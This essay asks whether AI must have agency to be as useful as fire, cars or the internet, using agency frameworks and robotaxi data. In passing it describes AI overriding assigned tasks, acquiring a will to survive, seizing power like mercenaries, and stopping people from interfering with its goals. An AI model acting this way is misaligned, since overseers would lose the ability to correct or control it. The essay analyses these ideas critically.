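# Tools, Infrastructure and Fire as Analogies for AI: Does a Technology Need Agency to Be Useful?

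## The two claims and the terms they use

People often compare artificial intelligence (AI) with fire, the car, the power grid or the internet. Each of these changed how people live, and none of them has aims or makes plans. Some people infer that advanced AI could be just as valuable while remaining a tool, a device that does its work while a person sets the goal and decides what to do with the result. Others reply that AI is different because much of what people want from it is to plan and act. The disagreement is about agency, which roughly means how much of the work of pursuing an aim a system does for itself. It matters for safety as well as economics, because many of the dangers that researchers fear from advanced AI involve systems that pursue aims on their own. If people could get most of the benefits without such systems, they would have a good reason not to build them.

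These comparisons use three kinds of technology. A car is a tool. The power grid and the internet are infrastructure, shared systems whose value comes from the many ways others use them. Fire is a self-sustaining process, one that continues and spreads through its own effects, without a goal. The argument requires only that none of them has agency.

### The argument and the reply

In premise form, the argument from older technologies runs as follows.

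1. Some of the most valuable technologies, such as fire, cars and the internet, have no agency.
2. So a technology can have great value without agency.
3. So advanced AI can have great value without agency.

The move from particular technologies to technology in general is sound, since a single example is enough to refute the view that great value requires agency. The examples can also be closer to thinking than fire is. Someone toasting bread over a flame has to watch it, judge how brown it is and adjust. A toaster holds the bread at the right distance from a predictable heat source for the right time, so neither the person nor the toaster has to watch it. AI Impacts' *Automated intelligence is not AI* uses the toaster and the self-cleaning oven to argue that devices that replace human thinking often do nothing that resembles thinking. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*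 compares large AI models with institutions such as markets and bureaucracies, which condense what many people know into a price or a statistic.

The step from technology in general to AI is weaker. Many technologies are useful without agency, but that doesn't show that AI would be, just as the many nourishing foods that need no cooking don't show that raw kidney beans are safe to eat. The argument also needs the premise that much of the value of advanced AI lies in things a system can deliver without agency, such as answers, predictions, designs, or plans for people to carry out. This may well be true, but facts about fire or cars can't establish it because it is a claim about AI.

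The reply has the same form.

1. Much of what people want from a general AI (an AI able to do most kinds of intellectual work that people do) consists of tasks that require planning and acting.
2. An AI without agency leaves the planning, the acting or both to a person.
3. So an AI without agency is worth much less than an AI with it.

Planning means searching for a course of action by predicting what different courses would lead to. Acting means changing something outside the system without a person approving that step. A program that only prints plans, however good, is planning but not acting. Gwern's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* states the reply bluntly, saying that people want to get to their destination without driving, not to get good advice about which route to drive.

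This argument also has a missing premise. "Much less" follows only if keeping a human in the loop (requiring a person to approve or carry out each step the system proposes) is slow, expensive or unreliable. If a person could approve and carry out every step without delay, expense or error, an AI that only made proposals would be worth nearly as much as one that acted. The size of the delay and expense is an empirical question, and the answer probably differs a great deal from task to task.

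Gwern also offers a short proof that an AI able to act is never less useful than a tool. Such a system can always choose just to answer questions, so it does as well as a tool when acting does not help, and better when acting helps. The proof assumes that the system has had enough data to learn when not to act. Even with that assumption, it does not show how much more useful the system would be.

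### Absolute and comparative usefulness

The argument from older technologies concludes something about absolute usefulness, whether AI without agency is valuable in its own right. The reply concerns comparative usefulness, whether AI without agency is as valuable as AI with it. Both conclusions can be true. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI without agency would add $10 trillion a year to the world economy and AI with agency would add $50 trillion. Ten trillion dollars is an enormous benefit by the standard of almost any earlier invention. It is also a fifth of fifty. (Both conclusions could be false as well, if AI of either sort turned out to be a disappointment.)

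It is a mistake to treat evidence about one claim as evidence about the other. A defender of tools who says AI would lose nothing by remaining a tool is making a comparative claim, and fire doesn't support it, because there is no fire with agency to compare with ordinary fire. The same mistake happens in the other direction. Holden Karnofsky, who apparently introduced the idea of tool AI (an AI that computes and displays answers or plans and leaves every action to people), wrote that it could be "extraordinarily useful". Gwern treats the competitive advantage of AI that acts as a reason to doubt this. But a better rival makes people less likely to keep choosing tool AI, which is a serious but separate concern, without making tool AI less useful than it was.

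The distinction also matters for decisions. Whether AI without agency is worth building depends on its absolute usefulness. How much people would give up by refusing to build AI with agency, and how tempted they would be to break any agreement not to build it, depend on the difference in usefulness between the two, which is $40 trillion in the invented example.

### The four parts of agency

Agency divides fairly naturally into four parts: having a goal, knowing the situation, planning, and carrying out the plan. For example, a woman wants to be at a hospital appointment by three o'clock. She knows where she is and that the buses are running late. She works out that walking would get her there earlier than the bus, so she decides to walk, and then she does.

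In this case one person has all four parts, but they can come from different places. A management consultant supplies a plan to a client, who has the goal and will act on the plan. The executor of a will does the planning and the work for a goal set by someone who has died. We can therefore ask which parts an AI system provides and which it leaves to people. A system that produces good plans for whatever goal a person gives it, but has no goal of its own, matters especially for the argument from older technologies. Such a system is conceptually possible, though it may be hard to build a very strong planner that doesn't acquire some aim during training.

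Philosophers usually define agency differently, as the capacity to act intentionally, which *Agentic AI, Medical Morality, and the Transformation of the Patient-Physician Relationship* (2026) cites as the standard definition. Critics object that this definition refers to mental states, whereas machines should be judged by their observable behaviour. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) also do not require human-like mental states, arguing that a robot can cross a room without beliefs that resemble a person's. They collected seven definitions of an agent from computer science, which differ on whether simple devices qualify. Russell and Norvig's 1995 textbook counts anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors, which includes a thermostat. Shavit and colleagues (2023) require actions that contribute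 to goals over an extended period, without anyone having specified the behaviour in advance, which excludes a thermostat.

Any sharp line between those two definitions would be arbitrary, which is one reason to treat agency as a matter of degree. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) calls agency a continuum. Another reason is that each of the four parts comes in degrees. *The Autonomous Agency Scale* (2026) sets out five levels for goals. At the lowest level, a system does only the task in the prompt. At the second, it breaks an assigned goal into sub-tasks from a template, and at the third, it adapts those sub-goals as it goes. At the fourth, it generates long-term objectives independently of its user, and at the highest, it overrides assigned tasks that conflict with its own purpose. Systems vary as widely in what they can carry out. Kasirzadeh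 and Gabriel contrast a financial adviser program that can only recommend trades with one that executes trades worth millions of dollars.

A system can have more of one part of agency without having more of the others. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, list seven capacities (representation, goal-directedness, expectation, decision-making, planning with self-monitoring, learning, and autonomy) and describe each system by a profile across all seven rather than a single ranking. Agency is also easily confused with running unattended and with intelligence. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, point out that a program can run calculations in the background without supervision, and so have high autonomy, but have less agency than a program that keeps stopping to ask for approval. Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based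 Agents*, argue that the usual tests of AI agents confuse agency with intelligence because they count finished tasks, and a system can fail a task through lack of ability or lack of persistence.

### Six cases

The table sets out what each of six systems supplies when a person uses it in the ordinary way.

| System | Goal | Knowledge of the situation | Planning | Carrying out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
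| Saw | None | None | None | None; a person moves it |
| Thermostat | A temperature that a person sets | One reading | None; it follows a fixed rule | Switches the heating on and off |
| Route planner | A destination that a person enters | Maps, traffic, the user's position | Compares routes | None; a person drives |
| Chess program | Winning, which its programmers fixed | The whole board | Searches many moves ahead | Makes moves, inside the game only |
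| Self-driving car | A destination from the passenger, plus sub-goals it forms on the road | Cameras, radar, maps | Plans the route and each manoeuvre, and replans | Drives |
| Language model that edits and tests code | A task from a person, plus sub-goals it forms on the way | Files, error messages, test results | Breaks the task into steps and revises them | Changes files and runs programs |

The saw has the least agency and the final two rows have far more, but the rows between them have no clear order. There is no good answer to whether a thermostat, which acts without planning, has more agency than a route planner, which plans without acting. *AGI isn't just a technology*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, calls agency a "branching spectrum" for a similar reason. At the low end, Chai and Railton see very little agency in a motion-sensitive light switch and somewhat more in a robot vacuum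 cleaner that learns a map of the room and starts when it detects dust. The thermostat has about as little agency as the light switch.

The chess program has a setting that determines whether it shows its best move for a player to consider or plays the move itself. The search is the same in both cases, and only the last column of the table differs.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rated four AI systems from 0 to 5 on autonomy, efficacy (how much a system can change, and in how consequential a setting), goal complexity and generality. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go and so resembles the chess program, scored 3, 1, 2 and 1, in that order. A Waymo driverless car scored 4, 4, 4 and 2. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model with access to software tools, scored 3, 3, 4 and 3, while the chat model ChatGPT-3.5 scored 2, 2, 3 and 3. The car can do more to the physical world than Claude can, but Claude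 can do more kinds of work. The pattern of a system's scores is more informative than any single score. The scores are the two researchers' judgements, based on descriptions of the systems, and both language models are now several generations old.

The system does not choose its own final goal in any of the six cases. Chai and Railton, in a paper updated in July 2026, observe that people still specify most of the goals of today's AI agents, and that the systems' freedom lies in forming sub-goals and carrying out plans. So AI with agency, as the reply uses the term, need not have purposes of its own. A driverless taxi has a good deal of agency even when it takes its passenger exactly where she asked to go.

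### How a language model becomes an AI agent

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. Developers turn it into an AI agent by writing a program around it, often called a scaffold. The program gives the model a task and a list of commands it may use, such as opening a file, searching the web or running a test. The model outputs a command, and the program executes it, adds the result to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. This loop continues until the model outputs a statement that the task is finished or the program reaches a limit. If a test fails, the error message is included in the model's next input, so the model can use it to correct the mistake.

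The four parts of agency come from different pieces of the system. The written task supplies the goal, the model plans, and the loop provides fresh knowledge of the situation and carries out the commands. *Perspectives on a Reliability Monitoring Framework for Agentic AI Systems* (2025) does not count ChatGPT alone as agentic, but it does count a system that takes a research question, finds the papers, filters them and summarises the findings. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel note that memory lets a system carry out a sequence of actions over time, and that the limited memory of many language models severely restricts their pursuit of long-term goals. A small change to the scaffold can also take agency away. If the program pauses before every command until a person approves it, the same model becomes much closer to a tool.

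### Whether agency belongs to a single system

Agency could be attributed to the model, to the model with its scaffold, or to both together with the person who wrote the task. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that which of these has agency cannot be settled until someone chooses a frame of reference. In their account, an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to pursue that goal. They argue that whether a system meets each condition depends on a prior choice by the observer. For example, the observer may or may not count a stick as part of the person holding it. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees can be described as having that goal, and a rock can be described as having the goal of rolling downhill. To dismiss such goals as meaningless, the observer needs a further principle,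 such as requiring that talk of goals help explain what the thing does.

Timaite and Castelle (2025) go further in *Agents without Agency*, denying that agency is a property of an individual system. They argue that it is a status people confer on one another, and sometimes on machines, in the course of social life, so it is a mistake to say that an AI model has "more" or "less" agency. They cite the anthropologist Laura Ahearn, who wrote that "agency is not a quantity that can be measured", and a study in which some people who talked with a chatbot came to regard it as an agent and others did not. They also argue that companies have a motive to present their products as agents, since a company that persuades the public of this can shift the blame for what its product does. Anoush Margaryan of Copenhagen Business School also denies that AI is an agent, in *AI is not an agent, AI is a tool*.

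Some researchers, however, think they can find at least part of agency inside a system. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) proposes examining how much a system's processing of new input depends on its own earlier states and outputs. It presents this dependence only as a necessary condition, so a system could meet it and still lack agency. Boddy and Joseph propose measuring agency from a language model's internal activations and raising or lowering it, but they have not yet tested this across different systems.

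Timaite and Castelle's objection is strong on responsibility, because how much a system does by itself does not settle who should answer for the results. It is weaker against the sense of "agency" that matters for usefulness. Two people may disagree about whether a robot vacuum cleaner is an agent and still agree that it cleaned the floor while they were out. How much of a task a person still has to do does not depend on whether anyone considers the machine an agent. The point about frames is easier to accept, because it requires only that the choice of frame be explicit.

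From here on, agency means the degree to which a system, rather than its user, holds a goal, keeps track of the situation, plans, and carries out the plan. The system is the device and all its software, including any scaffold. A goal supplied by a person counts as the system's own to the extent that the system keeps working towards it and adjusts to obstacles. An agent is a system with enough agency to pursue a goal over many steps without instructions for each one.

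## Who does the planning when people use a car, the internet or fire

When someone drives to work, the driver supplies nearly all the agency. She decides where to go, watches the road, chooses when to change lanes, and steers, while the engine adds force. The table shows how this division of work differs for the internet and fire. It also includes the electric motor, because the history of factories shows how much planning people may have to do before a powerful tool becomes useful.

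| Technology | Goal | Knowledge of the situation | Planning | Carrying out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | The driver's destination | The driver watches the road | The driver, perhaps with a route planner | The driver steers and brakes; the engine moves the car |
| Internet | Whatever its users want to send or find | Routers hold records of working paths; users understand the messages | Routers select paths; users decide what to send and why | Routers pass data along; users act on what arrives |
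| Electric motor in a factory | The owner's product | Workers and managers | Engineers arrange the machines; managers schedule the work | The motor turns a machine; workers guide it |
| Fire in a hearth | A household's wish for warmth or a meal | Someone checks it now and then | The builder of the hearth, in advance | The fire gives off heat; someone adds wood |

### A 40-minute commute

The passenger in a self-driving car does little except choose the destination and the time of the trip. CCAM Taxonomy's *Dynamic driving task (DDT)* (2025), an entry in a glossary of automated driving, excludes both choices from its definition of the driving task. Comparing a self-driving car with an ordinary one roughly shows how valuable the rest of the driver's work is.

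Suppose a woman drives 20 miles to work at an average of 30 miles an hour, which takes 40 minutes. (The average one-way commute in the United States took 27.2 minutes in 2024, according to Census Bureau figures reported by Newswav.) Walking at three miles an hour would take six hours and 40 minutes, so the car saves her six hours each way. A self-driving car would take just as long as an ordinary one, but it would free the 40 minutes she spends driving. In this example, the car without agency saves nine times as much time as adding agency would free. Adding agency would still free about 300 hours a year, assuming 230 working days and 40 minutes each way.

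The nine-to-one ratio depends on comparing the car with walking, though, and almost nobody would walk 20 miles to work. Without a car she would probably live closer or take a bus. If the bus takes an hour, the car saves her only 20 minutes, and she gives up an hour she could have spent reading. Freeing the driver's 40 minutes might therefore be worth more than the car's extra speed over the bus.

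Time she can use during a ride is also worth less than time she saves entirely, because she can answer messages in the back of a car but can't cook dinner there. The Urban Freight Lab at the University of Washington described a survey in which people put the cost of an hour of driving at $25 and an hour as a ride-hailing passenger at $21. The passenger figure fell to $13 when the researchers reminded them that they could do other things during the ride. On these figures, riding instead of driving for 40 minutes is worth about $2.70 to $8, while six saved hours at $25 an hour would be worth $150.

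The same people put the cost of spending an hour in a driverless ride-hailing car at $28, higher than for an hour of driving. They answered before driverless rides were on sale, so the higher figure probably reflects distrust of something unfamiliar. Still, it suggests that a passenger who spends the trip anxiously watching the steering wheel gains little free time.

### What people pay for robotaxis

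Driverless taxis now operate in many American cities, so there is some evidence of what people pay for them. In San Francisco, from late November 2025 to the start of January 2026, an average ride cost $19.69 with Alphabet's driverless taxi company Waymo, $17.47 with Uber and $15.47 with Lyft, according to Axios' *Tesla's robotaxis win on price, lose on wait times* (2026). Tesla charged $8.17, but its cars still carried a safety monitor and it was probably subsidising the rides.

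A passenger's time is free in an Uber as well as in a Waymo, since neither passenger is driving. Waymo's extra two to four dollars must therefore reflect other things, such as privacy, novelty or waiting time, rather than agency in the machine. To find the price of the freed 40 minutes, we would have to compare a fare with what it costs the same person to drive her own car along the same route.

The fares show that some riders no longer need a discount to ride without a human driver. *Consumer Preferences for Ride-Hailing* (2024) found in a choice experiment that people wanted large discounts before they would ride in a driverless vehicle, even when the trip took the same time. Yet Obi (2026), the price-comparison app behind the San Francisco figures, reports that Waymo first charged 30 to 40 percent more than Uber and Lyft and still found customers. The gap has since narrowed to between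 12 and 27 percent. The two findings needn't conflict, because people who dislike the idea of a driverless taxi don't book one.

Demand for Waymo's robotaxis has grown from about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 to more than 500,000 a week in 2026 (UA.News, *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*). In June 2026 the company began inviting frequent riders to join a membership for $29.99 a month (Popa, 2026, *Waymo launches a $29.99/month subscription for its most frequent robotaxi riders*). Members get priority for pickups and a 10 percent credit on their rides (Waymo, 2026). At the average San Francisco fare, the credit alone would cover the fee after about 15 rides a month, so Waymo evidently expects some customers to ride that often.

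However, most of these trips are much shorter than a 20-mile commute. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) uses the state regulator's data to show that rides with a passenger averaged 4.25 miles in the third quarter of 2026. In November, California banned Waymo's cars from its freeways after three drove into a construction zone and, the next day, another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. Waymo then suspended freeway rides for customers everywhere, as *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports. So for now, commuters who depend on a freeway can't make their usual trip in a Waymo.

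People also still supply some of the agency. Waymo's remote staff helped cars in California 161,824 times in the third quarter, or about four times for every 100 rides, according to Hubbard. This is far less than a driver's continuous attention.

A self-driving car may attract people more by the trips it makes possible than by the time it frees for the driver. Harb, Malik and colleagues (2022), in *Simulating Life with Personally-Owned Autonomous Vehicles through a Naturalistic Experiment*, gave 43 households around Sacramento a personal chauffeur for one or two weeks to simulate owning such a car. The households' mileage rose by 60 percent. More than half of the increase came from trips with only the chauffeur in the car, who ran errands or took the car home to avoid a parking fee. A more powerful engine would not have let the households send the car out without them. Mileage rose by 121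 percent in households with retirees, and older and disabled participants reported more freedom to travel at night and over longer distances. The long-term effect could be smaller, because the households may have made extra trips while they had the chauffeur.

The chauffeurs in this experiment were people driving ordinary cars. A passenger gets her 40 minutes back whether a person or a computer drives, so she needs someone or something else to supply the agency. Giving the car that agency is useful mainly because chauffeurs are expensive. The price of a chauffeur also limits what the car's agency can be worth, since few people will pay much more for a driverless car than for one with a driver.

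### How the internet finds a path

The internet needs much less supervision than a car. When a man in Lagos sends a photograph to his sister in Toronto, his phone splits the file into packets, small pieces of data that each carry the destination address. The packets travel through routers, which are computers that connect several links. Each router looks up the address in a table and passes the packet to the neighbour listed there, until the packet reaches Toronto. No router has a plan for the photograph or any record that the packets are parts of it.

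The internet consists of tens of thousands of separately run networks. Their routers build their routing tables from messages that neighbouring networks exchange under a set of rules called the Border Gateway Protocol. Each network announces to its neighbours which addresses it can reach. A neighbour that accepts the announcement may add its own number and pass it on, so the announcement carries a list of the networks along the path. A router rejects any path that already includes its own network, which prevents packets from going round in circles. It chooses among the remaining paths first by its owner's preferences, which usually favour cheap or profitable connections, and then by the length of the list. If a cable breaks, the neighbouring networks withdraw the paths that used it, and routers elsewhere switch to other paths without anyone having to work out a detour.

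None of these rules is designed to give good service across the internet as a whole. In what engineers call hot-potato routing, many networks hand a packet to the next network at the nearest connection to save their own capacity, even if the packet then travels further. Some planning does happen inside a single network, where routers often hold a map of all the links and calculate the shortest path across it. So it is a slight exaggeration to say that the internet has no agency, but it has very little, and none of it concerns what the messages are for.

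On the internet, the people who send and receive data do the planning. A man in Lagos sends a photograph to Toronto because his sister there wants to see it. Their phones keep count of the packets and arrange for missing ones to be sent again, while the routers between them carry the photograph the same way they would carry a bank payment or a stolen password. In *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (1984), the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer, David Reed and David Clark argued that only the computers at the two ends can fully check some things, such as whether a file has arrived intact, so the network between them can stay simple. Because new uses require changes only at the ends, the people who built the early internet didn't have to foresee online shops or video calls.

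People are not always at the ends of a connection. A phone can install an update while its owner is asleep. People also sometimes have to intervene in the middle. In February 2008 Pakistan Telecom tried to block YouTube inside Pakistan and accidentally announced to other networks that it was the best route to some of YouTube's addresses. Routers around the world followed their rules and sent it the traffic, and much of the world lost access to YouTube for about two hours, until engineers corrected the routes. The routers had no rule that distinguished this route from a good one, so the mistake had to be recognised by people who knew what the traffic was for.

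### Electric motors and the redesign of factories

Internet users could invent new uses without rebuilding the network, but factory owners who bought electric motors had to rebuild a great deal. The economic historian Paul David described their experience in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), when economists were puzzled that computers had done so little for measured productivity.

In a factory that ran on steam, one large engine turned a long shaft below the ceiling, and leather belts connected the shaft to the machines. The machines had to stand near the shaft, even if workers then had to carry half-finished goods back and forth. Factories often had several floors, which kept the shafts short. The shaft had to turn even when someone needed only one machine.

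When electric motors arrived, many owners replaced the steam engine with a large motor and kept the shafts and belts. They saved some fuel but little else. The big gains came after engineers gave each machine its own motor. They could then arrange machines in the order of the work, put up lighter, single-storey buildings, and stop one machine without stopping the others. David reports that electric motors supplied only about 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories around 1900, nearly two decades after the first central power stations opened. Their share took roughly two more decades to reach half, partly because owners had little reason to scrap equipment that still worked. He estimates that the spread of motors could account for about half of the acceleration in manufacturing productivity in the 1920s.

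The electric motor became extremely valuable without having any agency, but people took about 40 years to work out how to use it. So a powerful tool isn't always useful right away. The delay isn't evidence that the motor needed agency, or even constant direction, since engineers didn't have to rearrange a factory floor every day once they had set it up.

### How fire keeps going, and how people contain it

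Fire needs no steering from moment to moment, which makes it the hardest case for the view that someone must always be in charge. A wood fire needs heat, fuel and oxygen. Heat breaks down the wood and releases flammable gases, which mix with oxygen and burn. The burning produces more heat, which breaks down more wood. The hot gas rises and draws in fresh air at the bottom, which supplies more oxygen. This continues until the fuel runs out or something else interrupts the cycle, such as water cooling the wood or a lid cutting off the air to a burning pan.

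A fire can't find fuel that its heat and embers don't reach, though it can look purposeful as it moves through a forest towards dry wood. A hungry animal might search for a place to cross a river, but a fire burns out at the bank unless the wind carries an ember over.

People make fire useful mainly by controlling what it can reach. A hearth surrounds it with stone, which doesn't burn, and a chimney takes the smoke away while drawing air through the fuel. Someone lights the fire, adds a log now and then, and does other things in between. Before going to bed, people used to cover the embers with ash, which let in just enough air to keep them glowing until morning.

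An engine takes containment much further. In a four-cylinder petrol engine running at 3,000 revolutions a minute, each cylinder fires once every two revolutions, which makes 100 small fires a second. No person could direct them individually. The engine lets in a measured amount of fuel and air, ignites it at the right point in the cycle, and turns the expansion of the hot gas into motion. So although the driver is constantly busy, she controls the fire only by using the accelerator to increase or reduce it.

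### Agency in design and agency in use

One explanation of all these cases is that technologies without agency are useful because people supply the agency. If this means that someone has to direct the technology while it works, it is true of the car but false of the embers under the ash and of vaccines. A child who has two doses of measles vaccine is very likely to be protected for life. Thirty years later she may sit next to an infected stranger on a train, and her immune system will stop the virus before she falls ill, without her or a doctor having to notice it or decide what to do.

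The immune system detects the virus and responds to it, so it supplies something like knowledge of the situation and execution. But it doesn't predict the results of different responses and choose between them, and it isn't a person in charge. Saying that it supplies the agency changes the explanation from "people supply the missing agency" to "something responds to the situation", which a thermostat also does.

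A better reply is that people did their part earlier. Researchers developed and tested the measles vaccine, a health service decided which children should have it and when, and a nurse gave the injections. Somebody also had to build the hearth before it could hold a fire. We can call the planning and work people do before a technology operates "agency in design", and what they do while it operates "agency in use". Driving takes a great deal of both, while a measles vaccine takes a great deal of agency in design but practically no agency in use after the injection.

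If agency in design counts, the explanation is true of almost every technology, including AI agents, which people also design. An exception is when lightning starts a fire that usefully clears land where people later hunt. Nobody planned that fire, but people can't rely on such luck. Because the explanation applies so widely, it can't explain why a car needs a driver and a vaccine doesn't.

The difference seems to be how quickly the situation departs from the one the designers planned for. The measles virus has changed so little in the relevant respects that a vaccine from decades ago still works. Influenza changes faster, so the World Health Organization reviews the strains twice a year, once for each hemisphere's flu season, and manufacturers update the vaccine when necessary. Conditions on a road change from second to second. A child may run out between parked cars, and nobody could have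 predicted at the factory or that morning where she would be. Something has to notice her and adjust the plan within about a second, and in an ordinary car only the driver can do that.

People can also change the situation to suit the technology. A train driver doesn't steer, because the engineers who laid the track decided in advance where the train could go. The hearth and the rearranged factory floor are other examples. People can overlook this option if they assume that either a person must supply agency all the time or the machine must have its own. However, it makes the technology less flexible, since a train can't take a passenger to her front door unless someone has laid track there.

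So the older technologies don't support a general rule that usefulness requires agency in use, or a general rule that it never does. If an AI designs a vaccine that people will test for years, they have plenty of time to supply the judgement themselves, but they don't have that time when an AI drives through traffic. A person who had to approve each turn of the wheel might as well drive the car herself.

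## How the comparisons are used in debates about AI risk, and what they can prove

People who publicly compare AI with older technologies are usually trying to settle questions such as whether workers should fear it or what governments should do about it, rather than how useful it will be. The same speaker sometimes picks different comparisons for different audiences.

### A knife that decides and a chauffeur inside the car

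At the World Economic Forum's meeting in Davos in January 2026, the historian Yuval Noah Harari argued that AI is an agent and not just another tool. A person decides whether to use a knife to cut salad or to murder someone, he said, but AI is "a knife that can decide by itself". In the same remarks, transcribed in Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026), he also compared AI to mercenaries. He told a story, which he called part myth and part history, about Vortigern, a king of the Britons who hired Anglo-Saxons to fight his enemies in the north. They won, noticed that the Britons were weak and divided, and took the country for themselves. Harari thinks leaders who want AI to fight their wars overlook the possibility that it will take power from them.

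Comparing AI to mercenaries is a stronger claim than comparing it to a knife, because the mercenaries had an aim of their own. A coding agent that deletes the wrong files has chosen a bad way of doing what its user asked, whereas a mercenary who seizes the kingdom has abandoned his employer's aim. People still set the final goals of most AI agents, so the mercenary story fits today's systems only if they can also acquire aims that nobody gave them. Harari said that AI agents can acquire "the will to survive", which would make the comparison much closer, but he presented no evidence for it in the talk. The knife comparison fits better, if "decide" covers choosing means as well as ends.

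Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, also denied that AI is a tool, telling an audience in Washington in October 2025 that "AI is work" (transcript in *NVIDIA at GTC October*, 2025). He counted Excel, Word and web browsers as tools because people use them, and AI as a worker that can use such tools itself. His best example was the robotaxi, in which an invisible AI chauffeur does the work and the car is the chauffeur's tool. This distinction is sensible because the chauffeur supplies the agency while the engine supplies the force.

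Huang drew an economic conclusion from it. He put the market for software tools at about $1 trillion and the world economy at about $100 trillion, and argued that AI could reach the whole economy because it does the work itself. Yet the film that introduced his speech called AI "essential infrastructure" and compared it to electricity and the internet, which nobody would call workers.

Huang's statements in 2026 sound different again. In March he said he hoped that Nvidia would have 75,000 employees in ten years, working with 7.5 million agents, 100 for each person. He expected these agents to use the same engineering software as people, according to Computer Weekly's *Nvidia workforce to be dominated by AI agents in a decade* (2026). On the Lex Fridman Podcast he gave the example of a humanoid robot, which would heat food in the existing microwave oven rather than beam microwaves out of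 its fingers, as The Decoder's *The idea that AI will destroy software is "ridiculous"* recounts. On the same podcast he reassured people worried about their jobs that the purpose of a job and the tools for doing it are "related, not the same". Burleigh (2026), in *Nvidia CEO says that AI agents will make workers busier than ever*, takes this to mean that AI agents are simply instruments, though "instruments" is her word. By July he was saying that people should treat agents as tools, not as humanlike beings, according to Liang (2026), in *Nvidia's Huang says AI agents are tools, not humanlike beings*.

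Huang contradicts himself only if "tool" means the same thing each time. In October 2025 he meant something that does nothing until a person uses it. In July 2026 he was contrasting tools with humanlike beings. A robot vacuum cleaner that works while its owner is out isn't a tool in the first sense, but it is in the second. Similarly, AI agents can do a worker's tasks without being anything like a person. Each description also suits Nvidia, which can tell investors about a $100 trillion market and tell workers that they are only getting better tools.

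### Fire, electricity and "normal technology"

Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said in a 2018 television interview that AI was more profound than electricity or fire, and he said much the same in 2023. In 2018 he added that people had learned to use fire for their benefit but also had to overcome its dangers. The comparison is about how much AI matters. It could be true whether or not AI has agency, so it supports neither side of the argument about tools.

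The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a more detailed comparison in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). Thompson (2026) writes in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* that they place AI "in the lineage of electricity, the car, and the internet". They see AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control, and they think doing so requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs.

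Much of the argument in *AI as Normal Technology* is about speed. The paper divides the spread of a technology into invention, innovation, early adoption and adaptation. Narayanan gives an example of each in slides with the same title. Researchers invent large language models, and a company turns one into a product, such as an AI code editor. Some people then use it to make simple apps. Eventually people might change their habits so much that everyone has highly personalised software. A better model speeds up the first stage, but the others depend on product design, habits and organisations. The factory owners who bought electric motors but kept the old shafts and belts had completed only part of this sequence.

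Some readers took "normal" to mean that AI would be easy to adapt to. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor reply that they never meant to trivialise the task, and that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world. They kept "normal" to make clear that they were offering an alternative to the view of AI as a superintelligence unlike any earlier invention. They also restate their thesis that a long chain of causes connects a more capable AI to its effects on society, and that people can intervene at many points, especially when they deploy the AI. In their view, many of the limits on an AI's power lie outside the system, in laws, institutions and the physical world, so it could not remove them just by improving its own design.

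One critical post, *AI is not normal technology*, suggests that the essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That may be so, but it isn't evidence that the essay is wrong. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a better objection. If AI systems could think as flexibly as people do, they would be astonishing, and it would be odd to call them normal, even if their owners let them answer questions but never act. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that "normal" describes how a technology spreads and how people control it, and that even an astonishing technology can spread slowly. But calling AI normal in that sense tells us little about what it can do, which is what people who fear advanced AI mostly worry about.

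Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans compare large models with markets and bureaucracies in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*. When the price of wheat rises, a baker can learn that wheat has become scarce without learning about the drought that caused the scarcity. Likewise, a language model can pass on what people know without showing where it came from. The four researchers conclude that debating whether such models will become intelligent agents is a mistake. They would rather ask how the models redistribute knowledge, money and power, as people have had to ask about printing and markets.

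This is a good description of a model that answers questions. It is less complete for the same model in a scaffold (the program that lets it issue commands and see the results), because the model can then respond to a failed test by trying another approach, which a price doesn't do. The comparison with bureaucracies also doesn't show that large models lack agency, because bureaucracies consist of people who plan and act. A tax office, for example, may pursue the same debtor for years, write to his employer when he moves house, and change its approach when he hides his money.

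### Whether "technology" means "no agency"

In *AGI isn't just a technology*, Seth Herd thinks that when sceptics call AI a technology, they often reveal the real disagreement. He writes that AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly what "general AI" means here) would of course be a technology, but only in the way that humans are animals, which is true but misleading about how they behave. He suspects that people who talk this way aren't picturing a system that pursues goals and chooses its own sub-goals, such as stopping people from interfering with its projects.

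Herd's conclusion depends on agency. He says he would be far less worried if nobody were going to build AI with full agency. The argument made by Farrell and his colleagues also seems to depend on it, since they object to the picture of models as agents. Agency matters less to the argument of Narayanan and Kapoor, who have applied their framework to coding agents as well. Showing that agents would soon be common wouldn't refute them, because they disagree with Herd mostly about how far an agent could get before people and institutions stopped it. Huang calls agents tools and hopes to run 7.5 million of them. Herd's diagnosis is therefore right about only some of the people who call AI a technology, and asking them what they would conclude if AI did have agency would show which ones.

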